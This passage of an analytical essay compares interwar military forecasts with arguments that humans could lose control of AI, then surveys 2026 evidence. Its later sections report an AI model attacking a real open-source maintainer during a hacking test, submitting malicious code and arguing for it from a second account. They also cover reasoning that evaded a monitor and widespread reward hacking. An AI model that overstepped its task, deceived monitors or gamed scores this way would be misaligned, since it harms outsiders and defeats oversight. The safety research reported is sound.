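This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone who warned of a threat that never materialized can say it was deterred. That claim needs evidence that the weapon existed, that someone considered using it, and that fear of the response helped to stop them. Such evidence exists for gas, including the advice to Churchill in 1944. Preparations make the forecasts even harder to score, because if gas masks helped persuade Germany that gas was not worth using, the people who forecast an attack helped to prevent it.

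In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department made a forecast that would hold whether or not the enemy used gas. It called the use of gas "problematical" and assumed that if the enemy did not use it, high explosive would probably take its place. The department planned everything except special anti-gas services on that basis.

Some claims about a threat can be tested even if deterrence keeps it from being carried out. The peacetime accident in Hamburg was strong evidence against Halsbury's claim about one bomb in Piccadilly Circus. But no accident could show whether millions of people in masks would have kept working through weeks of gas raids.

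## Which features of the reasoning went with accuracy

Interwar forecasters were more accurate when they had worked out how the opponent would respond, and when their claim had already passed a test it could have failed. Both patterns come from ten claims about bombing and armor, and mostly held for carriers, submarines and gas. The evidence is thin, because the claims overlap and anyone who codes them already knows how the war went. Larger studies of technology forecasts include far more cases, but they mostly cover predictions about whether a device would exist rather than how it would affect a society.

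### Ten claims and seven features

The table lists ten claims with fairly clear results. It leaves out two with mixed results: Fuller's forecast that losing its headquarters would paralyze an army, and the Tactical School's forecast that bombers could disable an economy by hitting a few industries. Leaving them out makes any pattern look clearer than it was.

| Claim | Result | Untested step | Mass behavior | Considers opponent's reply | Passed a trial | Small sample | Wins alone | Interest |
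|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters cannot stop a well-flown bomber force (Walker) | Failed | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A ton of bombs causes 50 casualties in a crowded area (Air Staff) | Failed | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raids will make civilians panic and stop work (British officials) | Failed | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bombing will force a surrender within weeks (Douhet) | Failed | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
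| Heavy casualties need not cause panic (Haldane) | Held | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tanks working with other arms can break through and outrun the reserves (Guderian) | Held | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tanks need little help from other arms (Fuller, Liddell Hart) | Failed | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attackers could cross the Ardennes to the Meuse in about 60 hours (Prételat) | Held | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
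| Beating a large industrial state takes a series of offensives (Triandafillov) | Held | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A methodical defense will contain a breakthrough (French Army) | Failed | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

**Untested step.** A claim gets a yes if it depends on something nobody had seen happen. No bomber formation had fought its way through modern fighters, and no city's workforce had quit under bombing. The Air Staff assumed that casualties per ton would stay the same when raids became much heavier. Guderian's tanks had never driven for days into the rear of a major power's army, and the French had never tried their defense against an attacker who did not wait for his artillery. Other claims get a no because they relied on something already seen or simulated. Haldane had watched Madrid under bombardment, Prételat had simulated the advance he described, and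 the First World War had shown that industrial states could replace enormous losses. The claim that tanks could manage almost alone also gets a no, because the British had tested it, with bad results.

**Mass behavior.** Three claims depend on what large numbers of civilians would do. Haldane was right, while the officials and Douhet were wrong. Haldane had seen people under modern bombs, but the others relied on Londoners sheltering in the Tube and a stampede at a funeral. Their evidence was a bigger problem than the difficulty of predicting mass behavior.

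The **Considers opponent's reply** column covers countermeasures, including the attacker's answer to a defense. Guderian planned around antitank guns and enemy reserves. Prételat's exercise included a defending force, and Triandafillov's whole argument was that a beaten state would raise another army. Haldane asked how shelters and a fair sharing of danger would affect morale. Walker and Douhet discussed fighters but assumed that defenders would get no better at finding bombers. The Air Staff's multiplier did not account for shelters or evacuation, and the officials did not ask whether these measures would help people cope. Liddell Hart dismissed the antitank gun. The French did not ask how an attacker might avoid having to pause.

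**Passed a trial.** Three of the claims passed trials that could have gone against them: the people of Madrid could have broken, the improvised panzer division of 1935 could have got stuck in traffic, and Prételat's defenders could have held. The French claim had passed the hardest trial, the First World War, but conditions had changed by 1940. Triandafillov's claim gets a "no" on this feature because peacetime maneuvers could not test it.

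Six claims relied on small samples of raids, battles or exercises, and three of them proved correct. Prételat's claim relied on one exercise on one route, and it was correct because the Germans used that route.

**Three claims that a weapon could win with little or no support failed.** Walker thought bombers needed no escorts, Douhet thought they needed no army, and the British theorists thought tanks needed little infantry. The appeal of such claims is much older than the airplane. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Future of War*, a review of the historian Lawrence Freedman's book on past forecasts, traces a recurring desire to end a war with one crippling blow at the start. If people want to believe such a claim whatever the weapon, its popularity is not much evidence for it.

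**Interest.** Seven of the ten claims came from people whose service or campaign would gain if others believed them, and five of those seven failed. Of the other three claims, one failed. The French Army is counted among the seven because its forecast justified the army it already had.

The counts below show how many of the ten claims fit the expected pattern for each feature, assuming that considering the reply and passing a trial go with accuracy and the other five features go with inaccuracy. A feature unrelated to accuracy would fit about five claims by chance.

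| Feature | Claims that fit, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Considers opponent's reply | 10 |
| Untested step | 8 |
| Passed a trial | 8 |
| Wins alone | 7 |
| Interest | 7 |
| Mass behavior | 5 |
| Small sample | 4 |

### The test on carriers, submarines and gas

The three best-fitting features can now be tried on the held-out cases.

| Claim | Result | Untested step | Considers opponent's reply | Passed a trial |
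|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft can sink battleships (Mitchell) | Held | Yes | No | Yes |
| High-level bombers can sink moving ships (army airmen) | Failed | No | No | No |
| A carrier may become more powerful than a battleship (Sims) | Held | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing can stop torpedo planes attacking from several sides (Sims) | Failed | Yes | No | No |
| A ship with ASDIC has a fair chance against an accurately reported submarine nearby (navy specialists) | Held | No | Yes | Yes |
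| Submarines will never again threaten Britain's shipping (Naval Staff) | Failed | Yes | No | No |
| An enemy will drop gas on British cities (many writers) | Failed | Yes | No | No |

For all seven claims, whether the claim had passed a trial matches whether it proved accurate. Mitchell's tests of 1921 supported the claim about sinking battleships but not the one about hitting moving ships from high up. American war games and fleet exercises tested carriers many times, and the carriers did well often enough to support Sims's claim. British exercises against submerged submarines tested the specialists' claim about ASDIC reasonably well but barely tested the Naval Staff's.

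In six cases, the forecast was accurate if it considered the opponent's reply and inaccurate if it didn't. Mitchell is the exception. His targets had no crews to fight back, yet he turned out to be right. The gas forecast shows that the reply can be retaliation as well as defense. Most people who expected gas attacks on cities left out the threat of retaliation, which probably helped prevent those attacks.

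Whether a forecast relied on an untested step was a much weaker guide to its accuracy, fitting four of seven cases. In hindsight this is not surprising, because almost any forecast about a new weapon includes something that nobody has tried. It is more useful to ask what tests the other steps have passed, and whether anyone could test the remaining one.

None of the seven claims is that a weapon would win a war alone, so they provide no second test of that feature. They also provide no second test of reliance on mass behavior, because no air force dropped gas on cities in the countries that had prepared for it.

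### Vividness, confidence and interest

Tone was no guide to accuracy, as the equal confidence of Fuller and Douhet suggested. Fuller's lurid account of London under gas proved wrong, but his picture of headquarters captured by night and leaderless troops in panic, which was just as lurid, came partly true at Sedan. Prételat's dry estimate in hours was accurate, but the Air Staff's dry multiplier was not. An eminent committee of psychiatrists was also wrong when it wrote to a ministry predicting millions of mental casualties.

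Institutional interest is harder to judge. It fits seven of the ten claims, and a service that wants bombers might well come to believe in them. But the same navy made both British forecasts about submarines, and one was right while the other was badly wrong. Interested people also tend to know the most about the subject. Guderian, for example, wanted panzer divisions and had spent years finding out what they could do.

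Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that made their own field important, and tested this directly. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and nonspecialists to estimate the chance that various countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they asked similar questions about changes to national borders. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists did so less. Both underestimated the chance of border changes, by similar amounts.

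Specialists were also more accurate on nuclear weapons. Each forecast's score was the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so zero is perfect. Specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, specialists did no better (0.097 against 0.092). The groups were tiny, with 4 specialists among 13 people in 1988 and 11 nuclear specialists among 34 in 1997, and academics answering an anonymous questionnaire had less at stake than an air force seeking funding. Still, the nuclear result is a reason not to dismiss a warning just because it comes from someone who works on the danger.

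### How much ten claims can show

In the first table, five of the six claims that failed had passed no trial, compared with one of the four that held. On these figures, the lack of a trial is about 3.3 times as common among failures as among hits (5/6 divided by 1/4). If someone gives a new forecast a 30 percent chance of being right and then learns that it has never passed a trial, dividing the odds of 3 to 7 by 3.3 lowers that chance to about 11 percent.

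But this calculation treats ten overlapping claims as independent. The forecasts of panic and surrender failed together, and several of the armor claims were tested in the same few weeks of 1940. If the ten carry as much information as three independent cases (a guess, but not an extreme one), every count shrinks to three-tenths of its size. With counts that small, it is common to add one imaginary case to each category so that a few observations can't produce an extreme ratio. The ratio then falls from 3.3 to 1.6, and applying it lowers the 30 percent to 21 percent. If the person also sees only an even chance that a pattern among interwar weapons applies to the new subject, the answer is about 25 percent.

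Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the coding was not blind. The column on the opponent's reply fits all ten claims, which is suspicious. Douhet wrote at length about fighters and antiaircraft guns, and a coder who had never heard of radar might well give him a yes. Walker could get one too, since he had a plan for beating off fighters. With those two changes, the column would fit only eight claims. It is easy to see that a forecaster missed a countermeasure when you know what it was, but much harder to judge without that knowledge whether he had thought about countermeasures enough.

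The choice of claims is another problem. Historians remember Prételat's exercise because the Germans confirmed its prediction two years later. Other officers may have run exercises that predicted events that never happened, and nobody would have had much reason to write about them. Famous failures are remembered because they make good stories. A sample of famous successes and failures leaves out ordinary forecasts, which might show no pattern.

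The features were also chosen after the outcomes were known. If seven features were as random as coin tosses, the chance that at least one would match the outcomes of eight or more of the ten claims is about one in three. No two claims have the same answers on all seven features, so anyone could combine the features into a rule that matched every outcome, and could still do so if every outcome were reversed. The held-out cases matter for this reason, even though the same knowledge of the war affects their coding.

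### Larger collections of forecasts

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assembled a much larger set of forecasts. It contained 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, written between 1991 and 2000 by five authors, one of them a novelist. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts in their own fields, making 637 assessments in all. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, the technology was fully tested, on sale or in experimental use anywhere in the developed world. Judges could give partial credit, and the researchers settled disagreements among the judges.

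The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensing, communications, cyberwarfare and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that fire directly at a visible target scored lowest, at 0.50. By a looser standard, 72 of the 81 forecasts (89 percent) at least identified a promising line of research. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) repeated the conclusion that accuracy is 76 percent or better, depending on the definition.

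These figures are impressive for forecasts made 20 years or more ahead, but several choices made them easier to achieve. The researchers dropped forecasts that were too vague to score. They also removed conditions, so a claim that something was possible if research went well became a claim that it would exist, which could lower or raise an author's score. The list includes one author's forecast that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft and another's that no such weapon would be available, so the average does not describe any one person's view of the future. Both researchers worked for the Army's own laboratory, which plans research decades ahead and so has some interest in a finding that long-range forecasting is feasible.

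The most important omission, as the two researchers acknowledge, is technologies that nobody forecast. An expert in 1932 could have predicted faster bombers, heavier bomb loads and better tanks, and scored very well by 1940. Those predictions would have left out radar, which did more than any of the predicted advances to prevent the knock-out blow.

Measured accuracy depends at least as much on the scoring rule as on the forecasters. Kott and Perconti compare their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14 percent of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. But that study required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a 20-year forecast had to be right to within six years either way. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist by the deadline. They also cite Richard Albright's 2002 review of *The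 Year 2000*, the 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed what Open Philanthropy counts as 100 technology predictions. About 80 percent of the predictions on computers and communications came true, while fewer than half of the rest did.

In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu found that people with deep knowledge of one field who learned from past errors predicted best, while people who applied one big idea to everything did badly. This fits Guderian and Douhet, but both the choice of forecasters and the scoring are open to question. Luu started from a list of well-known futurists, found that all of them had poor records, and then added more successful forecasters from memory. Scores for the same predictions can also differ widely. Supporters of the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that 86 percent of a list of his predictions had come true, but Luu checked that list and got 7 percent.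 A critic in *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* would also have scored many of the records quite differently.

To avoid choosing people for their correct predictions, Holden Karnofsky commissioned a review of nonfiction by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction. He reports the results in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. Asimov and Clarke got about half of their long-range predictions right, and Heinlein about 35 percent. Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, takes this as a reason not to dismiss long-range forecasts. He admits that nobody knows what score to compare these with. Whether half right is a good score depends on how surprising the predictions were.

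Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked for lessons in old forecasts and found little of value, partly for lack of a baseline. Most of the forecasts gave no probabilities, and many were too vague to judge. Very few studies were designed to show which factors made a forecast accurate, and that last criticism applies fully to the table of ten interwar claims.

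### Predicting a device and predicting its effects

Kott and Perconti scored whether a technology existed, not how much difference it made, because the difference depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. Douhet would score quite well by that standard. He expected fleets of bombers carrying two tons each, and the air forces of the 1940s had them. The aircraft Fuller imagined, carrying 5,000 pounds of bombs, were ordinary by 1943. Both men were wrong about what the bombs would do to a city and its government.

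One reason for the gap is that engineers work to make forecasts about devices come true, while defenders work to make forecasts about a weapon's effects fail. If an engineer's first design fails, engineers can try another, and one success anywhere is enough. The British built radar stations and shelters to prevent the damage that theorists had predicted from bombing.

Devices also tend to improve along fairly steady trends. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, combined data on direct-fire weapons from medieval bowmen to modern tanks. His measure was roughly the energy each could aim at a target per unit of weight and time, and it doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterward. Extending that trend in 1920 would have given a fair idea of the tank of 1940. A population's willingness to go on working follows no such trend,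 and the Air Staff erred by treating casualties per ton of bombs as if it did. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable The Future of War* blames many failed predictions about war on extrapolating current data in straight lines. Both views can be right if extrapolation works for machines but fails for how people respond to them.

Even forecasts about devices can badly overestimate or underestimate progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-range questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had since been settled. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters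 had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Progress on three other AI tests was also faster than most forecasters had expected. But forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen fuel and carbon capture.

The same study found no link between people's accuracy on these short-range questions and their estimates of long-run catastrophic risk. So a good short-range record does not yet help us decide whose warnings about AI to believe.

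### What this allows one to say about AI

In *Douhet and the Singularity*, Brett Holman, the historian who writes Airminded, compares the prophets of airpower with believers in the Singularity, the idea that accelerating technology, above all AI, will soon change human life beyond recognition. He points out that both groups say the past is no guide to the future and then extrapolate from it. Frank Morison, for example, spent three quarters of a 1937 book on the air raids of the First World War and the rest explaining that they gave only a hint of what the next war would bring. Morison calculated that bombers sighted over Beachy Head at 11:00 would reach the London suburbs at 11:12. He assumed the bombers would be detected by sight, but within a couple of years Beachy Head had a radar station. Holman concludes that the Singularity's believers are about as likely to be right as the airpower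 prophets were.

The comparison fits some AI forecasts much better than others. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) distinguishes people who think AI is bound to transform society from people who think it probably will. Kurzweil belongs to the first group. The historian Henry Adams also belongs there in spirit, since he extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The philosopher Nick Bostrom belongs to the second group. In 2009 he made the outcome depend on two conditions, that current trends continue and that superintelligence is technically possible, and he guaranteed neither. Fisher and Severini suspect that the second group still holds some of the first group's assumptions. Even so, readers can check whether an argument's stated conditions hold, which they could not do with Douhet's talk of mathematical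 certainty.

Holman's conclusion also faces a simple logical objection. People have worried about many things that never happened and many that did, so a single failed warning shows only that warnings can fail. Anyone who cites the bomber can be answered with another case, possibly from the same war. In an April letter to The Guardian, Rand (2026) compared present complacency about AI with the French generals' failure to imagine what tanks would do to them in 1940. Advocates of caution about AI like to cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Such cases prove no more than the bomber does. To get a probability from history, one would need a fair sample of past warnings and some reason to think AI belongs in it, and nobody has either.

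A more careful argument from the bomber is that a long chain of reasoning will usually meet obstacles its author did not foresee, which can be argued without counting past failures. A surprise is more likely to break one link than to strengthen them all, and when people have reason to oppose the outcome, they will cause some of the surprises deliberately. On this view, someone in 1932 could not have predicted radar but should have predicted that something would make the bomber less effective. The exception is an argument backed by a well-tested theory that rules out most surprises. Physicists could expect a nuclear chain reaction to work because they understood neutrons well enough to judge that interference was unlikely. Douhet had no such theory of cities, and no one yet has one for how advanced AI will behave or how societies will respond to it.

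This argument is stronger than the simple comparison, and the interwar cases mostly support it, but it can also predict wrongly. In 1960 the same reasoning would have predicted that an effective defense against nuclear missiles would soon appear, and no country has yet built one that can reliably stop a large attack. Support from the 2022 forecasting exercise is mixed. Progress on hydrogen fuel and carbon capture was slower than forecasters expected, as one would expect from friction, but progress on the AI tests was faster. The argument is also weaker where an outcome can come about in several ways, since an obstacle may block only one of them.

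Friction is also a better reason to expect a delay than to rule an outcome out. Tetlock and colleagues calculate the chance that an event with a constant yearly probability f happens within T years as 1 − (1 − f)<sup>T</sup>. A 1 percent yearly chance becomes 63 percent over a century, and if unforeseen obstacles halve the yearly chance, the total is still 39 percent. A forecaster who accepts the friction argument should therefore push back the expected date, widen the range of outcomes, and trust a detailed scenario much less than the general claim behind it.

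Historical comparisons can be useful even when they don't supply a probability. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Hatz found that many of the lessons did not depend on the two technologies being similar, although critics often object that they differ too much. Learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson. The interwar record can similarly help readers examine each step of an AI argument by asking whether the step has been tested under conditions like those in the forecast, and whether the argument allows for what people will do to stop that step from happening. The same questions apply to reassuring forecasts, since the French Army's confidence in its defense in 1940 was also a prediction about a new technology.

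## Arguments that humans could lose control of AI

The main argument that people could lose control of AI is a chain of claims, like Douhet's argument for the knock-out blow:

1. Developers build very capable AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own.
2. Some of these agents are misaligned.
3. Tests and safeguards fail to catch the problem.
4. The misaligned agents gain so much power that people cannot stop them.
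5. People never regain control.

By December 2026, developers had built such agents, and researchers had caught some of them attacking strangers' computer systems and cheating on their tasks. No AI system had taken power that people could not take back, so the claim that one could still rests only on argument.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

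| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
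| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The argument depends on the idea that power helps with almost any aim. An agent with a task to finish has a reason to acquire money, computers and influence, and to prevent people from switching it off, even if it isn't hostile to anyone.

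Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40 percent because developers might be able to train out most visible power-seeking, and could limit what a system can do and where it operates. He also thought $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, might provoke a response strong enough to keep people in control.

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. Low guesses for the premises gave a result of about 1 percent and high guesses gave about 40 percent, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent. He also doubted the argument on general grounds, because very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and he admitted that most of the people he discussed it with already worried about AI. Douhet expressed no such doubts, but tone was a poor guide to accuracy between the wars, so Carlsmith's modesty is not evidence that he is right.

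### Why multiplying steps can understate the risk

Multiplying the probabilities of its steps makes Douhet's forecast look weak, but it can do the same to a sound forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump even odds at each and arrived at a chance of about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination.

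One cause of the error is forgetting that each step, if it happened, would be evidence about the later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of four steps toward catastrophe has a 90 percent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the four chances gives about 6 percent. But the right answer is the average of 0.9 and 0.1 each raised to the fourth power, or about 33 percent. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the next step has an 82 percent chance and the later ones about 90 percent. Carlsmith asked what each premise's chance would be if the earlier ones held, but acknowledged that people find it difficult to imagine fully accepting something they now doubt.

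Adding premises also tends to lower the final probability, because few people like to call anything 95 percent likely. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. This only weakly supports his first estimate, because he had tried to keep the two sets of numbers consistent.

Carlsmith's six premises also leave out some routes to the same outcome. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He therefore treated the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

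Still, some outcomes require many things to happen, and this can be easy to miss in an argument with only one or two premises. Someone who asked in 1932 only whether bombing would win the next war could easily have overlooked that it might frighten civilians without making their government surrender.

The first two premises now look close to certain. Setting both to 100 percent and keeping Carlsmith's other 2021 estimates gives about 10 percent. That may still be too low by his own reasoning, because he counted on decades of research to make alignment easier, but capable agents arrived within about five years.

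### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think the danger is far greater than Carlsmith's figures suggest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost every mental task. Nobody has built such a system, so humanity's survival so far is no evidence against their forecast.

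Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how developers make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behavior scores well in training, rather than writing its aims into it, and many different aims could lead to the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children but produced people who use contraception. They conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly have aims nobody chose, and would pursue them with resources that people need to live. They argue that developers would have only one real chance to get it right, because nobody could correct a failure after such a system had taken control.

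They do not claim to know how the AI would win. They point out that an amateur playing a top chess program cannot predict its moves but can predict who will win.

A forecaster who is 95 percent sure of an outcome that needs five steps has to be about 99 percent sure of each step. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their argument is not a chain of this kind, because many routes lead to the same outcome and blocking one would not help much.

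Critics have disputed both the comparison with evolution and the claim that there will be only one chance. Carlsmith had already noted that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans can control much of how they train AI. In response to the book, the philosopher William MacAskill similarly argued that developers can test and reshape a model's behavior in ways that evolution could not. The writer Clara Collier argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which the book does too little to defend. If abilities grow gradually, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems.

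The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks. We know a strong chess program will beat an amateur because amateurs have played such programs countless times, under fixed rules and with equal pieces. An AI system would start out dependent on people for its chips and electricity, and there is no record of similar contests. It might still win, but to be nearly certain of that, we would need a well-tested theory of how trained AI systems behave, which nobody has.

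### How far the evidence reaches

The table marks how much of each step researchers had seen by December 2026.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build very capable agents | Observed | Agents that carry out long tasks are in wide use |
| Some are misaligned | Observed on a small scale | Agents have attacked real targets and cheated against instructions |
| Safeguards miss it | Partly tested | Some incidents escaped notice for months |
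| The agents gain decisive power | Argued only | No case |
| The loss is permanent | Argued only | No case |

Under Carlsmith's definition, a capable system need only outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research. The best models now do this in parts of mathematics. They can also make and carry out plans that depend on how people will react. Competition gives companies a clear incentive to build better models.

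### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up its own development, people will have less time to notice and correct failures. The best evidence that AI is doing this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, sent staff there from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data.

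METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. On the main measure, an index that combines scores on many tests, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

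METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI R&D. Outsiders cannot check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

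This evidence makes faster progress at Anthropic likely, but it is weak evidence about other companies. Speed matters to the argument for the same reason it mattered in an armored breakthrough, where the attacker had to outrun the defender's reserves. Britain took more than five years to get from the first radar trial to a working defense in 1940. If AI improves twice as fast, a safeguard that takes five years to build will face systems that have made what used to be ten years of progress.

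### An attack during a British test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 model could hack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the model ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

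According to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, after the model's first attempts failed, it wrote malicious code and submitted it to a real software project that one of the network's servers used. When the project's maintainer refused the code, the model submitted a new version and used a second account to argue for it. The maintainer did not accept the new version either, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

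Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of its 43 runs. In its first report on the incident, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts by AI agents at two challenges.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI then tried to find out why the model had attacked, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

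With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it carry on, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they then told it not to attack, in a new section of the summary, it usually stopped, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument for this claim. For example, 90 percent of Mythos 5's answers cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. None of the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. The researchers called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let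 them finish a task. Anthropic suggested a different cause, "momentum", in which the model's notes and earlier actions implied that someone had already approved its plan. Both explanations could be true.

The incident is strong evidence that a model can act against its developers' intentions even when it can explain, if asked, what is wrong with the action. It is much weaker evidence that models seek power for its own sake, because Mythos 5 was apparently trying to finish its assignment. But Carlsmith's argument only requires systems to seek power as a means to something else, and Mythos 5 did try to gain access and influence as a means to an end.

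To see whether the behavior was limited to one incident, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a hacking challenge with a permitted target and notes showing that earlier attempts had failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason in its written reasoning. The Mythos and Opus models are from Anthropic, and the GPT models are from OpenAI.

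| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

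GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it expected to fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might attack more often. Opus 4.8's measured rate may be too low because most of its runs ended early, when they reached the limit on how much text the model could process.

### What the safeguards missed

Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of such tests, which found three of the incidents. The company found the fourth, from January, only in August, among records the search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million records, mostly from testing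 and training, found nothing else as serious.

That total suggests that severe incidents are rare only if the scan could recognize them, and there is some reason to doubt that it could. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the four incidents, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

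Telling models not to cheat has had mixed results. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a test of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It happened in 80 percent of runs with the original instructions, and adding a request not to cheat didn't change the rate. Asking the model not to "reward hack" lowered the rate to 70 percent, but asking it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended raised it to 95 percent. MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence, so it had an interest in choosing striking examples. But the UK government's testers also see the problem often. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, in July 2026 the institute found cheating in all of its tests of computer-hacking ability.

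### Misbehavior among many agents

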